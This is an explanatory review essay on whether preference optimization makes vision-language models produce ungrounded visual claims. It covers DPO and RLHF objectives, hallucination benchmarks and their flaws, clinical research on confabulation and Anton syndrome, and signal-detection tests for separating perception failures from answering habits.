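# Does preference optimization make vision-language models confabulate or ground their claims?

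## What is an ungrounded visual claim, and what does preference training change?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. People ask such models to caption photographs, read signs or answer questions about a scene, and the models sometimes describe things that the image does not show. Developers try to reduce these errors with preference optimization, which trains a model to be more likely to give answers that were judged better and less likely to give those judged worse. This training can tie a model's answers more closely to the image, but it can also reward fluent answers that aren't based on the image.

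In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) showed models a photograph of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and asked for the rider's gender. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, answered that the rider was a woman. A version with extra training on human-annotated data answered that the rider was a man. A third version, which the team had trained on human preferences, answered that the image showed only a parked motorcycle and that the rider's gender could not be determined from it. This answer was better, but it still discussed whether the rider might be a man or a woman, so it kept part of the false premise that there was a rider.

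An ungrounded visual claim is a statement about what an image shows that the model's visual input does not support. "A woman" and "a man" are both examples. Most papers use the word hallucination, usually for content that contradicts the image, but ungrounded claims also include guesses that happen to be right. Asked where another photograph was taken, the preference-trained model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston, which Sun and colleagues present as a more helpful answer. Their reference answer mentions only a slogan welcoming visitors to Houston, Texas. Houston has two large passenger airports, so if the sign shows only that slogan, the model guessed the name, and its claim is ungrounded even if it is correct.

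### From image to answer

Most of these models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *RE-ALIGN*). In the larger of Sun and colleagues' models, the encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into squares 14 pixels wide and turns each of the 576 squares into a vector. The projector, here a single linear layer, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called image tokens, together with the question tokens and produces the answer one token at a time.

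This design does not require the answer to depend on the image tokens. A language model with no image can complete a sentence about a person riding a motorcycle, because its training text contains many similar sentences.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) describe three training steps in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Developers first pretrain the image encoder on images and, separately, the language model on text. They then align the two on pairs of images and captions until the language model can produce a sensible caption. Finally, in instruction tuning, the model learns from example questions and answers about images. For LLaVA, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these examples, about 150,000 dialogues, from captions and object positions without access to the images.

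Preference optimization, if it is used, comes after that. As late as February 2025, *MM-RLHF* (2025) said that leading multimodal models seldom went through a rigorous alignment stage. Much of the published evidence therefore comes from researchers who added the stage themselves to small open models such as LLaVA.

### What preference optimization changes

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sun and colleagues showed crowdworkers two answers to the same question about an image and told them to pick the one with less invented content, or the more helpful one if neither invented anything. Ten thousand such choices cost about $3,000. The team then fitted a reward model, which assigns each answer a number such that preferred answers tend to score higher. In the last step the vision-language model trains to maximize

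E[ r(v, x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | v, x) ‖ π₀(y | v, x) )

Here v is the image, x is the question, and y is an answer sampled from the model. r is the reward model's score, and E is the average over images, questions and sampled answers. π(y | v, x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

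Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. For any given reward, the best possible model has a known form: take π₀, multiply the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this expresses the reward as β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one compares them. What remains is the DPO loss, given here with the image added to the prompt:

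L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | v, x) / π₀(y⁺ | v, x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | v, x) / π₀(y⁻ | v, x) ) ) ]

Training lowers L, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. E is now the average over the collected pairs, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

In the motorcycle example, y⁺ is "No one is riding it" and y⁻ is "The rider is a woman". Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.30 (these numbers are invented, and real sentences have far smaller probabilities). At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Each training step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a stronger push on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. If the probability of y⁺ doubles to 0.04 and that of y⁻ halves to 0.15, the loss drops to 0.41 with β at 0.5.

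The loss would be exactly the same if y⁺ had stayed at 0.02 and y⁻ had fallen to 0.075. Only the gap between the two ratios counts, and the formula does not determine where the freed probability goes. Some of it may go to "The rider is a man". Nor does it matter to the loss why the gap widened. The model may have come to rely on the empty seat, or it may have picked up that "no one" is a safe reply to questions about riders. The image v stands in every term, but it is the same image on both sides of the comparison. (Some later variants also compare images.)

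The effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on how the two answers in a pair differ. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, sampled two answers from the model and chose as y⁺ the one with the smaller share of mentioned objects that an object detector did not find in the image. Their results also show the effect of β. Before this training, LLaVA-1.5 named at least one absent object in 35.0% of its descriptions. Training reduced this to 18.4% with β at 0.5 and to 14.7% with β at 0.2. Coverage, the share of the objects present that the descriptions mention, fell from 51.7% to 48.7% and 46.6% respectively.

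### Four measures and their blind spots

Most claims about progress rest on a handful of benchmarks. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the oldest, CHAIR, which has two forms. CHAIRi is the number of absent objects mentioned divided by all objects mentioned. CHAIRs is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. If a caption describes a woman with a phone on a bench, and only the bench is absent from the image, its CHAIRi is one third.

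Training a captioning model to raise its score can also make it mention absent objects more often. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning models before and after reinforcement learning on CIDEr, which rates similarity to human captions. For a model called TopDown, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. One weaker model improved slightly on both measures.

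The original CHAIR metric covers 80 kinds of object and does not penalize wrong colours, wrong spatial relations or omissions. The score also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. A model can also lower its score by describing less. In Compagnoni and colleagues' comparison, a rival method, REVERSE, cut the share of faulty descriptions to 10.2%, but coverage fell to 26.9%, about half the original level. For this reason, *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting F1, which also reflects omissions, alongside CHAIR.

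Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative. It uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest. The absent objects come from one of three lists: random objects, objects common in the dataset, or objects that often appear alongside those in the image (the "adversarial" list, which is the hardest). The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything has precision 0.5 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.667. One of the first models Li and colleagues tested answered "yes" to almost every question.

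Since then POPE has turned out to be fragile in several ways:

- **Labels.** Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the images and found 9.3% of the "yes" labels wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 on average F1 dropped to tenth.
- **Reading off the answer.** Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that one way of scoring LLaVA-1.5 compares two vocabulary entries which the model never produced in 9,000 questions. Switching to the entries it does produce moved F1 on the adversarial list from 76.1 to 82.2. Five of the six papers they surveyed reported smaller gains than that for their methods.
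- **Phrasing.** Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, rewrote the questions in negated form, so that the right answers flipped. The accuracy of one model, Qwen-VL, fell from 79% to 50%, which is chance.

F1 can also hide a shift towards answering "yes". Neuhaus and Hein tested InternVL2.5-26B and a preference-optimized version of it. On the original labels, the preference-optimized version gave more correct "yes" answers (1,439 of 1,500, up from 1,402) and many more false ones (311, up from 217), yet F1 changed by little more than a point. The 8-billion-parameter pair shifted the same way, but only slightly, so these results only hint at an effect of preference training.

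*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 1,004 images, using both free descriptions and yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations. For the descriptions, it reports CHAIR (the share of mentioned objects that are absent), coverage (the share of annotated objects that are mentioned), Hal (the share of responses with any absent object) and Cog (the share of mentioned objects that annotators had marked in advance as tempting but absent). The AMBER Score is the average of 1 − CHAIR and the F1 on the questions. These measures can rank models differently. GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than the open model CogVLM (4.6% against 5.6%) but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%), while covering more of the scene. AMBER does not check the free descriptions for wrong colours or relations.

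AMBER's F1 can also mislead because Wang and colleagues compute it with "no" as the target answer, whereas POPE's target is "yes". A model that starts answering "no" more often can therefore gain on AMBER and lose on POPE without using the image any differently. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that after a preference method called RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5's AMBER F1 rose from 74.7 to 84.5 and its CHAIRs fell from 51.0% to 20.8%, but its POPE F1 fell from 85.9 to 78.9. A shift towards "no" would explain both F1 changes, but the scores cannot prove that it happened.

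Sun and colleagues' MMHal-Bench comes closest to ordinary use. It has 96 open questions in eight categories, including questions about objects that are not in the image. GPT-4 rates the answers from a list of the image's contents and a human reference answer, without receiving the image. Its verdicts agreed with human ones 94% of the time in a check on two models. But Yan and colleagues tested more models and found that MMHal-Bench correlated less strongly with human judgement (0.75) than POPE did (0.96). Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well. They also chose questions that the original LLaVA would fail, so comparing a later model with it exaggerates the later model's improvement.

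### Three causes behind one number

Even a perfect count of ungrounded claims would not explain why the model made them. Any of three possible causes could have produced "The rider is a woman".

The first is a **failure of perception**, in which the information needed for the answer never reaches the model's internal representation of the image in usable form. Perhaps the motorcycle was so small in the frame that the encoder's output was much the same as it would have been with a rider. The second is **image neglect**, in which the model represents the empty seat but its answer depends on the wording of the question instead. The third is an **answering disposition**, a learned tendency to give a confident, complete answer when the evidence calls for doubt or abstention. For example, when asked about the gender of a rider in a helmet and thick leathers, the model may register everything visible,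 and its answer may even vary with the picture, but its training has made "a man" or "a woman" far more probable than "the image does not show that".

Researchers have long suspected that these errors have mixed causes. Rohrbach and colleagues compared each captioning model's mistakes with the predictions of two simpler models, one using only the image and the other only the preceding words. Captioning models that invented more objects tended to make mistakes that the words alone would suggest, such as a fork beside a plate of broccoli. *VTK-Bench* (2026) points out that hallucinations that look identical can have very different causes. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) distinguishes three causes: limits of perception, learned associations, and false presuppositions in the prompt. It attributes most errors of modern models to the last two. These two causes do not correspond exactly to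 neglect and disposition, because a model that accepts a false presupposition may be ignoring the picture or may have learned to answer questions as asked.

A single hallucination rate combines errors from all three causes. Suppose a model gives 30 ungrounded answers per hundred questions, ten from each cause. Preference training might remove the ten that come from the answering disposition but add ten from neglect of the image by making the model rely more on the question's wording. The rate would still be 30. It might also fall to 20 because the model declines to answer more often, including on images that show the answer plainly. The remedies also differ by cause. A sharper encoder does little for a model whose answers do not depend on the image, and rewarding abstention cannot restore a detail that the encoder lost.

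## What does clinical research on confabulation show?

Some people with brain damage fluently give false answers, which clinicians call confabulations. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch, in a chapter titled *Confabulation*, called them "honest lying" because the patient typically does not intend to deceive anyone and does not know that the statement is false. The answer alone does not show whether the patient lacked the information, retrieved the wrong information, or failed to check what came to mind.

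### From Korsakoff to Kopelman

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation around 1890 in patients with severe memory loss, many of them heavy drinkers. Korsakoff syndrome, as doctors now define it, results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) and impairs memory and learning far more than other mental abilities. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man, C, who drank a bottle of whisky a day and whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. It was the early 2000s, but C gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He also said his brother had emigrated, though the brother visited him every week. Some of his false statements had once been true. For example, he said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year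 before, a job he had held 30 years earlier.

In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished two forms of confabulation. Momentary confabulations were remarks with which a patient covered a memory gap to avoid embarrassment in conversation, and fantastic confabulations were dreamlike stories. N. Berlyne kept this distinction in 1972, but described momentary confabulations as real memories displaced in time, which patients produced only when questioned. In 1987 Michael Kopelman renamed the momentary form "provoked" and the fantastic form "spontaneous", as Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023) recount in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. The new names describe how a false statement comes about, not how strange it is. A provoked confabulation is a false statement that a patient makes in reply to a question, while a spontaneous confabulation is a false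 account that a patient offers unprompted and may act on.

Kopelman based the distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation on a comparison of memory errors. When patients with Korsakoff syndrome or Alzheimer's disease recalled short stories, their errors resembled those of healthy people who recalled the stories after a long delay. He concluded that provoked confabulation can be a normal response to a weak memory. Recall always involves some reconstruction, as Psychiatric Times explains in *Confabulation: Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry*, and reconstruction from a weak memory easily goes wrong. Kopelman thought spontaneous confabulation came from frontal lobe damage combined with memory loss.

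Spontaneous confabulation could still have been a more severe form of the same disorder as provoked confabulation. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested this on 16 patients with severe amnesia. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if the patients had acted on a false belief, and six had. They measured provoked confabulation by the number of false words patients added when recalling a word list. A 58-year-old woman, after surgery for a ruptured aneurysm, packed her suitcase and told a nurse that she had to look after her little boy, who had not eaten yet. Her children were all adults. She added no false words when recalling the list. A 42-year-old woman with a head injury added 37, while the typical healthy person adds one or none, but she never confabulated in conversation. Since each form can occur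 without the other, they are probably separate disorders.

Patients who added more false words also remembered more real ones (the correlation with delayed recall was 0.76). Schnider and colleagues suggested that these patients searched their damaged memory harder and so brought up more of both. This pattern resembles the trade-off between invention and coverage in image descriptions. However, *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) found no such correlation in 29 amnesic patients. False words in list recall also did not correlate significantly with false answers to questions (0.22). "Provoked confabulation" therefore covers at least two phenomena, and only the false answers to questions are much like what a vision-language model does.

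### Anton syndrome

People with Anton syndrome have cortical blindness, meaning blindness caused by damage to the visual areas of the brain, yet they insist that they can see. They have anosognosia, which is unawareness or denial of one's own deficit, and they usually give false descriptions of their surroundings.

*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa et al., 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who had already had three brain haemorrhages. These had damaged the back of the left half of his brain, and a new haemorrhage damaged the back of the right half. When he arrived at hospital, he could not identify objects by sight, though he recognized them by touch. He did not blink when something moved suddenly towards his eyes, but his pupils still reacted to light, which indicated that his eyes and optic nerves were working and that the problem was further back.

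Surgeons removed part of the blood clot. On the fifth day the man could give his name, the month and the hospital he was in, and he could follow simple commands. He said he could see, but when a doctor held up a pair of scissors, he reported a white coat. Another time he misidentified a watch and, when corrected, insisted he was right. Some sight returned over the following weeks, and by then he admitted his vision was poor. Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out that delirium contributed to his answers, and they had no formal measurements of his sight.

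*Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (Zukić, Sinanović and colleagues, 2014) describes a 76-year-old man whose brain showed no electrical response to visual stimuli. He maintained that he could see, but when his doctors asked him to describe the physician in front of him, his description was completely wrong.

Most people with cortical blindness know that they are blind, as Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021) point out in *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*. Loss of sight therefore isn't enough to produce false visual reports. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues propose that patients who make such reports also have a fault in monitoring, the process by which people keep track of how well their own faculties work. Their patient, JC, had damage to both visual areas and to the right frontal and parietal lobes.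 At home he tripped over furniture, told his wife that she had left a mess, and kept asking for the keys to his truck.

JC's case is weak evidence about which damage mattered, because he also believed that he was dead, he had bleeding inside both eyes, and his doctors could not give him formal tests. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, list two candidates for the second fault besides a faulty monitor. The speech areas may be disconnected from the visual areas and produce replies without input from them. Or other pathways may feed false images to the speech areas, in which case the monitor could be working normally but receiving bad signals.

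A case from Bern is some evidence that false images don't fully explain the denial of blindness. *Case Report* (Nagysomkuti Mertse and Müri, 2022) describes a 57-year-old man whose usual sight returned within about nine weeks, but who still maintained that he had never been blind and blamed his glasses. False images are unlikely to explain his denial once he could see again, although he had also had severe memory problems and may not have remembered being blind. Anton syndrome is rare (a 2024 review cited by Ferreira and colleagues found 72 cases), and nearly everything known about it comes from single patients. The existence of a second fault is well supported. It is most likely a fault in monitoring, but nobody has established this.

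### Can confabulating patients say "I don't know"?

Bonhoeffer's explanation, that patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment, is the oldest and the closest to the idea that a model has learned to answer regardless of the evidence. Schnider and colleagues tested it by mixing 15 questions about real people, places and words with 15 about invented ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" A patient with a general urge to fill gaps should answer many of the fake questions, much as a model might describe an image it was never given.

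Healthy people answered 0.8 of the 15 fake questions on average. Spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 and the other amnesic patients 1.1. These differences were not statistically significant, and nine of the 15 patients who took the test answered no fake questions. Schnider and colleagues concluded that an indiscriminate desire to fill gaps is not a common cause of confabulation. But only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Two of those five answered more fake questions than any healthy person did.

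Nahum and colleagues later found some support for gap-filling. They gave patients a similar set of fake questions and a confabulation questionnaire about their own lives, general knowledge, and the current time and place. Patients who answered more fake questions also gave more false answers on the questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. This result depends heavily on one man, who had the highest score on both measures and told staff that he was a spy and that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter. Nahum and colleagues published each patient's scores, and without his, the correlation among the other 14 falls to about 0.30.

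The same questionnaire contains items to which the normal answer is "I don't know". Nahum and colleagues left these out of their detailed analysis because patients rarely confabulated on them. Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2020), in *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, gave a longer version with 30 such items to two people with Alzheimer's disease. Both responded correctly to all 30, even though one, a 77-year-old woman, told stories of journeys she had never made, and the other, a man in his late fifties, was convinced that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could meet a lover.

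Kopelman's patient C and an earlier patient of his were exceptions, confabulating more than normal on the "I don't know" questions about their own lives. C's claim about working as an aircraft technician the year before was an answer to one of these questions. He also said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. But most of the patients in these studies could admit ignorance on some questions while they confabulated on others, so a general inability to say "I don't know" cannot be the main cause. The kind of question probably matters, because an invented name brings little to mind, whereas a question about yesterday can call up many real memories from other days.

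### Misplaced memories and failed checks

Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, build their account on such memories. In their view, most confabulations are habits or repeated events that the patient mistakes for a single event. When a doctor asked a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome how her illness had begun, she described a sore throat that kept her from going to school and said that her mother had called a doctor. Only her age makes the answer odd. Bizarre stories made up less than 5% of the confabulations in the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review. Their account also explains why patients confabulate about the future as well as the past. It does not fit every patient, though, since Belli and colleagues could classify only two of the 77-year-old woman's five false answers as habits.

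Moscovitch and others attribute confabulation to faulty retrieval. On their account, a question activates a wrong memory, and the patient fails to check and reject it. Nahum and colleagues cite studies that support this view, in which confabulating patients got more details wrong than other patients when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories. Those errors are hard to explain as personal memories displaced in time. In Nahum and colleagues' own study, patients who gave more false answers also tended to be slower on a test that requires alternating between two sequences (correlation 0.86), which suggests poor mental control more generally.

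Armin Schnider's theory concerns patients who act on their confabulations. In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013), he describes a patient at his clinic, a retired psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions because she was convinced she had to see patients of her own. Schnider argues that a region at the base of the frontal lobes normally signals, within about 300 milliseconds, that a memory does not belong to the present. When damage stops this signal, every memory that comes up feels current.

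He tests the theory with a series of pictures. In the first run, patients say whether they have already seen each picture during that run, and familiarity is enough to answer correctly. About an hour later they see the same pictures in a different order, and must again report only repetitions within the current run. Now every picture is familiar, so a patient has to sense whether the familiarity comes from this run or the earlier one. The score is

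TCC = FP₂ / Hits₂ − FP₁ / Hits₁

where TCC stands for temporal context confusion, FP is the number of pictures that the patient wrongly reports as repeated, and Hits is the number of repetitions that the patient correctly reports. The subscripts give the run. For example, a patient with 36 hits in both runs whose false reports rise from 4 to 22 scores 0.5.

In 1996 every spontaneous confabulator who took this test scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy person. In the 2012 study the average score was 0.52 for patients who acted on their confabulations and 0.18 for other amnesic patients. A second task gave a similar result. Patients guessed which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose, and had to switch when the disk did not appear. The confabulators stayed with the old face 74% of the time and the others 24%. Combined with a memory score, this error rate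 classified 93% of patients correctly. Nahum and colleagues chose the classification rule using the same patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

No other theory of confabulation has made predictions this accurate, but Schnider's own group developed the tests and supplied most of the evidence. The theory also explains only some kinds of confabulation. Nahum and colleagues concluded that false answers to questions have several causes, including poor mental flexibility, gap-filling and, in some patients, a failure of reality filtering.

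The philosopher William Hirstein proposed a two-stage account that covers both memory disorders and Anton syndrome. First, a false memory or perception arises. Then the person asserts it because a check that would normally prevent this has failed. On this account, intact checks keep most cortically blind people from confabulating. Hirstein adds that a confabulator's claim is ill-grounded, and that the person would know this if their brain were working properly.

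*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* objects to that last condition with an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Shoppers chose between identical pairs of nylon stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by its knit or its sheerness. The shoppers had healthy brains, but people cannot observe the causes of such choices, so no amount of checking would have corrected their explanations. A false explanation therefore does not always mean that a check has failed.

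Another difficulty is that the account cannot be proved wrong if researchers infer the failed check only from the patient's false claim. It needs separate evidence about checking, and Belli and colleagues' two patients provide a little. The man knew very well that his memory was failing but still made florid false claims. The woman did not recognize her memory problems, yet she confabulated less over time. Knowing about a deficit in general seems to be different from catching the particular false claims it leads to.

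Treatment may improve the second of these abilities. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports a trial with a waiting-list control group. Patients improved only after treatment, when they remembered material more accurately and were better at telling whether they had seen, heard or imagined it. The trial was small, and the control patients received no alternative therapy, so some of the benefit may have come from extra attention.

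### A clinical typology applied to a language model

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies Kopelman's typology to a language model because accuracy does not distinguish refusing to answer from inventing an answer. A model that refuses two thirds of the questions can have the same score as one that invents answers to two thirds of them.

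The study converts three features of patients' behaviour into measurements. For confident delivery it uses entropy, which for each token is

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token and the sum runs over all of them. H is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. For storytelling, the study uses a ratio that measures how much the model elaborates on its answer. For failed self-monitoring, it uses the gap between the confidence that the model reports and its actual confidence. From these measurements each response falls into one of six categories. The categories agreed well with human labels on 50 examples (κ = 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

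The study analyzed 200 responses to trivia questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small text-only model. With step-by-step reasoning off, the model refused to answer 69% of the questions and answered 3% correctly. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, answered 17% correctly and confabulated on 66%, which the study divides into 29% spontaneous and 37% provoked confabulations.

The model had the same weights in both conditions, and so the same stored knowledge. Whether it refused or invented an answer therefore depended on more than that knowledge. Reasoning raised the share of attempted questions it got right from about one in ten to about one in six. But the model also went from attempting at most 31% of the questions to attempting all of them, and most of the additional answers were false.

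The clinical labels fit less well. Every response answered a question, so all of the confabulations were provoked in the sense that clinicians now use. The study applies "spontaneous" to answers that are confident, elaborate and coherent, but Schnider and colleagues had already criticized definitions of that kind as arbitrary. One of their spontaneous confabulators went into a doctor's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt. His false belief was ordinary, and he was classified as a spontaneous confabulator because he acted on it. The study thus measures the style of a model's wrong answers. It does not show that the mechanisms found in patients also operate in the model, and it does not compare models before and after preference training.

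### What carries over to vision-language models

Patients can have a deficit without recognizing it, so the deficit and the patient's awareness of it need separate tests. Doctors who suspect Anton syndrome first test what the patient can see, then ask whether the patient believes he or she can see. For a vision-language model, the corresponding questions are whether its representation of the image contains the necessary information, and whether it abstains when that information is missing.

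Amnesia is also a rough parallel to image neglect. Schnider and colleagues found that some spontaneous confabulators recognized repeated pictures as well as healthy people did. These patients had stored the information but misjudged which memories applied to the present.

The problem has very different origins in patients and models. Most of these patients had working memory or sight, and working checks, until an injury or illness damaged them, and some recovered. A model has no earlier healthy state to compare with, and its training may never have produced a check. The patients also were not trained with rewards for answers that evaluators preferred. Bonhoeffer's idea of embarrassment seems like a human version of the pressure those rewards create, but the evidence for it is thin, and even strong evidence would not show what preference optimization does to a model.

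The word "confabulation" has changed meaning in machine learning. A language-model paper also titled *Confabulation* (2024) defines it as an impulse to turn the available information into a coherent story, and emphasizes its benefits. This claim is about narrative style, so clinical findings about false memories are not evidence for or against it.

This research does not show that a model has experiences or believes what it writes. Clinicians infer a patient's belief from a pattern of behaviour, such as packing a suitcase or becoming upset when someone mentions that the children are grown up. A single sentence about an image is not enough to establish such a pattern. Anosognosia means that a person is unaware of a deficit, but when a model describes an image it never received, the description does not show whether the model is aware that it has no image.

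## How can a failure to see be told from a habit of answering?

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether there is a dog in a photograph of a lawn with no dog on it. The model may have mistaken a shrub for a dog, or it may say "yes" to most questions of this kind. It takes many answers to distinguish these explanations. Psychologists met the same problem when they asked people to report faint lights and sounds, because some people say "yes" at the slightest suspicion and others wait until they are sure. Since the 1950s, they have used signal detection theory to address it.

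### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory treats the evidence for a dog as a single quantity that varies from image to image. Images with dogs produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. If H is the share of dog images that get a "yes" and F is the share of dogless images that get one, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

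The function z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two groups of images. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. A negative c means the model is biased towards answering "yes", and a positive c means it is biased towards "no".

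Here are three invented models, each answering about equal numbers of images with and without dogs:

| Model | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.16 | about 2 | 0 | 84% |
| B | 0.93 | 0.31 | about 2 | about −0.5 | 81% |
| C | 0.69 | 0.31 | about 1 | 0 | 69% |

B and C both claim a dog in 31% of the images without one, so they look equally bad if we count only false claims. But B distinguishes images with a dog from images without one as well as the original does, and a higher threshold would make it perform just like the original. C is worse at distinguishing them, and with a threshold high enough to bring F down to 0.16, it would find only half of the dogs.

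Real models differ in the same way. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) asked two models whether videos included a moment of contact. Qwen2.5-72B had a hit rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 37%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 83% and 67%. Both models have a d' of 0.51, but c is +0.08 for Qwen and −0.70 for Gemini.

A change in the criterion can also look like a reduction in hallucination. Contrastive decoding runs a model a second time on a corrupted input and subtracts the resulting scores, which should remove guesses that don't depend on the image. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of it on POPE's yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-1.5 began with 3,453 hits on the 4,500 questions whose answer was "yes" and 257 false alarms on the 4,500 whose answer was "no". That gives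 a d' of about 2.3 and a c of about +0.4, so the model was too reluctant to say "yes". Adding the same constant to the score for "yes" on every question, which uses no information about the image, raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of the three methods did.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had found that one of these methods raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on questions where the model said "yes" too rarely. On a harder set, where the model already said "yes" 54% of the time, the same method raised that share to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

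These two numbers do not identify all three causes of ungrounded claims. C's low d' could come from a failure of perception or from image neglect, since both make the answer depend less on the dog. And c measures only the balance between "yes" and "no", so a model with a c of zero may still answer every question about a picture it never received.

### A battery of tests

Further tests change one thing at a time and ask the same question again.

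A researcher can leave out the image without comment and count how often the model answers as if it had seen one. Some models do not accept a question without an image, so *Seeing without Looking* (2026) substitutes a black image.

One test is to swap the image. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replace the photograph with an unrelated one that contains none of the objects in the question. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes scoring a swap of medical images by how often the answer changes or by how far accuracy falls.

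An edited copy of the same photograph gives a sharper comparison, because everything except the relevant object stays the same. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, also tell the model to draw a box around every instance of the object, and then compute

USE = P( the two answers differ | the two sets of boxes differ )

Both images in a pair come with the same question, so a guess based on its wording cannot produce a difference between the answers. In one pair, an editor had changed the number of legs on a pig. Qwen3-VL-8B drew a different number of boxes for each image but gave the same count, so it located the legs but did not use them in its answer. In another pair, the editor had removed a person, and the model failed to see the change because it still drew a box where the person had been.

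A researcher can test for this by making the image harder or easier to see. *Seeing without Looking* makes it harder by mixing an image I with random noise N as (1 − p)I + pN, with p at 0.5, 0.75 and 1. To make it easier, a researcher can crop the image to the object or let the model use more image tokens. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen more tokens on a set of questions about small objects in large pictures. On the questions where its boxes had been wrong, accuracy rose from 49% to 78%, while step-by-step reasoning left it at 48%, so these were mostly failures of perception. On counting questions about edited animals, extra tokens raised the share of correct box counts from 29% to 44%, but correct answers only from 4% to 8%.

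**Permit "I cannot tell".** The model gets the same questions with a third option, on clear images as well as unclear ones.

**State that the image is missing.** The researcher removes the image again, but the prompt now mentions its absence.

A researcher can read a model's internal representation with a probe, which is a simple, usually linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The probe learns to tell "dog" from "no dog" on some images, and the researcher then tests it on others.

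The table gives the prediction for a model with only one of the three faults.

| Test | Failure of perception | Image neglect | Answering disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | Low d' | Low d' | Normal d'; c may be far from zero |
| Remove the image | Reports that there is no image | Same answer as before | Confident answer, perhaps a different one |
| Erase the object | Boxes and answer both stay | Boxes change, answer stays | Both change if the edit is plain |
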